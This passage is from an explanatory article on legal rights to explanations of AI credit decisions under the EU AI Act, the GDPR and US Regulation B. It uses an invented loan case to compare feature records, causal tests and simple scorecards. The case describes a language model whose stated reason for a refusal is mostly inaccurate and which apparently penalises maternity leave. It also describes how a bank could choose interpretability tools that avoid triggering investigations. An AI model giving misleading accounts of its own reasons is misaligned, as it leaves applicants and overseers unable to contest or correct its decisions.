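The GDPR right covers only automated decisions, so a company may argue that it doesn't apply when an employee signs off on each case. The right in the European Commission's *Article 86* is broader in this respect, because it covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

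Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists the relevant uses. A bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, and that systems already on the market are exempt until someone redesigns them. The bank's argument seems stronger on a literal reading, so people who want an explanation now should probably rely on the GDPR.

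An article from AlgoSoc, a research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect even after that, because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR right. Article 86 may be most useful when a person makes the final decision but relies on the system's output.

*Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report on the theory behind Article 86, approaches the right to an explanation in terms of human understanding. This fits the article's wording, since "main elements" suggests a short account that leaves out most technical detail. The duty also falls on the deployer, which often has no access to the model's activations. If Article 86 required feature records, a bank that used a closed model through its developer's interface could not comply without the developer's help.

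### Refusing credit in the United States

US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before language models existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

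The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If a scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with credit. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor lowered the score. US law therefore requires an accurate list of the main factors but not the rest of the procedure, whereas the EU right also covers the logic.

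The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules for many lenders, used to have guidance on applying them to AI. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms still have to give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that explanations produced after the fact are approximations, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. Circular 2023-03 told lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

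The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, which advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. The bureau said the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

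The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender that uses a language model must still give accurate and specific reasons, but it no longer has current CFPB guidance on what this means for AI. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method for finding the reasons, so feature records are optional. A lender that used them would need to check that they identified the right factors.

### A refused loan

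An invented case shows how the kinds of evidence compare. Elena applies to a European bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank runs an open-weight language model on its own computers. The model reads her application form, bank statements and a letter from her employer, then gives the application a score from 0 to 100 and a short written reason. A reviewer makes the final decision but almost always refuses applications that score below 60. Elena's application scores 52, and the model's written reason is "irregular income".

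The bank also records features. Leaving out those for grammar and formatting, these are the strongest where the model writes its score:

| Feature label | Strength |
|---|---|
| Irregular income | 3.1 |
| Late payments | 2.4 |
| Maternity leave | 1.9 |
| Formal letters | 1.5 |

The record seems to support the written reason. But how strongly a feature is active doesn't establish how much it affected the score, so the bank runs some tests. It changes one thing in the application at a time, runs the model 20 times on each version and averages the scores:

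| Change to the application | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| Same yearly income, paid in equal monthly amounts | 54 |
| Late payment removed | 55 |
| "Maternity leave" changed to "training leave" | 63 |
| Monthly income raised from €1,900 to €2,300 | 61 |

Making Elena's income regular adds only 2 points, so the written reason is mostly wrong. Changing one word about her leave adds 11 points and turns a refusal into a pass, although her income and the length of her leave stay the same. The bank may have discriminated against her unlawfully.

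The bank can also remove features inside the model. Removing "maternity leave" raises the score to 61, and removing "irregular income" raises it to 53. This supports the results of the edits, but the bank didn't need to remove features to know that something was wrong.

Each kind of evidence is useful to different people:

| Evidence | Elena | The bank's reviewer | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
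| Feature record | Labels that she can't check or act on | A hint that maternity leave is worth testing | A reason to ask for tests |
| Causal test | What would have changed the result | Evidence that the written reason is wrong | A result that it can repeat on this and other applications |
| Plain statement of reasons | Which facts counted and what she can contest | The position the bank will have to defend | A claim to compare with the tests |

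The law entitles Elena to the plain statement. If maternity leave had played no part, the bank could tell her, "With your current debts, we would have approved this loan at a monthly income of €2,300. Yours is €1,900." This statement is short, specific and easy to challenge if the bank has her income wrong.

In Elena's real case, however, that statement would hide the main problem, even though both of its figures are correct and a higher income would have changed the result. Usually more than one change would reverse a decision, and a company can choose to mention the least embarrassing one. The Court's requirement to explain the principles actually applied should prevent this, and so should the US rule against leaving out a principal reason. But Elena can't tell that anything is missing, so only someone who sees the full set of tests could enforce these rules.

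Elena's right to an explanation may depend on how much the reviewer contributed. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Since the bank's reviewer almost always follows the score, Elena could argue that the GDPR covers her case. If she lost, she could fall back on Article 86 once it took full effect.

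A regulator would also want to know whether other applicants had the same problem. Suppose the bank has refused 200 applications that mention maternity leave. When it changes that wording, 38 of them pass, compared with only 4 when it makes an equally small change to some other detail. This would be much stronger evidence of discrimination than Elena's case alone, and the test requires no access to the model's activations.

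Features are most useful when the bank doesn't know what to test. Suppose another applicant never mentions maternity leave, but her bank statements include payments to a baby shop and a maternity clinic. The bank can't test for an effect by changing the words "maternity leave", because they don't appear. But if the "maternity leave" feature is still active, the reviewer can look for the cause, find the payments and see what happens when they are removed. A bank without feature records might eventually run the same test, but only if someone thought to check those payments.

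### The case for requiring internal evidence

A company can comply with a law that requires accurate reasons only if it can find out what the reasons were. With a language model, the easiest source is the model's own written explanation, which may be wrong, as in Elena's case. If companies can rely on that explanation without checking it, they can appear to comply by giving reasons that are plausible but may be false. Requiring evidence from inside the model would make this harder.

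Editing inputs is a good check, but only for factors that someone thinks to edit. A model that reads whole documents may use thousands of details, including indirect clues to someone's health, religion or ethnicity. Evidence from inside the model could help companies and regulators decide which factors to test.

A legal duty might also give outside auditors better access, which now depends on what the developer allows. As models get better at reasoning without writing anything down, a rule that gives authorities only the text models write will provide less of the relevant evidence.

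### The case against it

The methods may not be ready for this. Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features, so two banks using the same model could produce different records for the same application. Attribution graphs also give no satisfying insight into how a model handles most prompts, and a regulator could hardly punish a company for that limitation.

The field also changes quickly. If a 2024 law had required sparse autoencoders, companies would still have to use them, even though several of the largest developers now use simpler probes to detect misuse.

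Mandatory feature records could give false assurance too. Suppose a regulator requires banks to investigate whenever a feature related to maternity reaches a strength of 2.0. One bank's SAE represents maternity with a single feature, which reaches 3.0 on some applications and triggers an investigation. Another bank's SAE splits the concept into two features that reach 1.5 each, so the bank never has to investigate, even if its model treats applicants the same way. A bank could even choose its SAE to avoid investigations.

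Trade secrets are a weaker objection to disclosure than companies sometimes suggest. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person requesting access may see. It also held that Austria couldn't have a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access. A company could therefore show its internal evidence to a regulator without publishing it.

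Security is a more serious problem, because anyone who can read a model's activations freely may learn or steal something valuable. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), giving auditors access to technical information, such as logs and monitoring systems, can improve the assurance they provide but makes leaks more likely. Using the company's own auditors reduces this risk but raises doubts about their independence.

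The best argument against requiring internal evidence in Elena's case may be that the bank didn't need a language model to score her. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that organizations should make high-stakes decisions with models people can understand, instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. She thinks this often sacrifices little or no accuracy when the data are well organized, as credit histories usually are.

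A simple scorecard shows the advantage. Suppose the bank gives points for four factors, and an applicant needs 60 to pass:

| Factor | Elena's points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income relative to debts | 9 | 25 | 16 |
| Savings | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Payment history | 22 | 30 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| **Total** | **55** | **100** | **45** |

Elena still doesn't get the loan, but the bank can say exactly why. Her debts and low savings lost her the most points, and 5 more points on any factor would have been enough. Maternity leave isn't on the scorecard, though the bank should still check that the "time in current job" factor doesn't penalize it indirectly. The bank doesn't need an SAE or a causal experiment to find these reasons, because the scorecard is the whole decision procedure.

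The bank could still use a language model to read the documents and fill in Elena's income, debts and savings. If the model misread a bank statement, an employee could catch the error by comparing the figure with the original. No current scorecard can write software or hold a conversation, so the argument for simpler models mostly concerns decisions about people, where the right to an explanation is also strongest.

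A law could require companies to show that the reasons they give are accurate, without naming a technique. A bank that uses a scorecard could show its table of points, while one that uses a language model could provide the results of its tests, whether or not they involve features. For an authority to repeat those tests, the bank would also have to keep the exact input and access to the same version of the model. If the model is closed, its developer would need to cooperate, because the bank can't rerun a version that the developer has switched off.

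### Voluntary practice in the UK

Voluntary standards are easier to revise than laws. On October 12, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The post sets out the challenges frontier developers face, the technical practices the institute considers most urgent, and how it plans to develop those practices with industry and others.

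The institute has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a long task, decide what to investigate closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators already struggle to find the important parts of transcripts thousands of pages long, and a feature record of the same task would be far longer.

Shared practice could make internal evidence more useful before any law requires it. Developers could agree, for example, to publish false alarm rates for tools that read activations and to report cases where the tools found nothing. Regulators would then know better what they could reasonably demand. But developers can ignore a voluntary standard, and those with the most worrying results have the strongest reason to ignore it.
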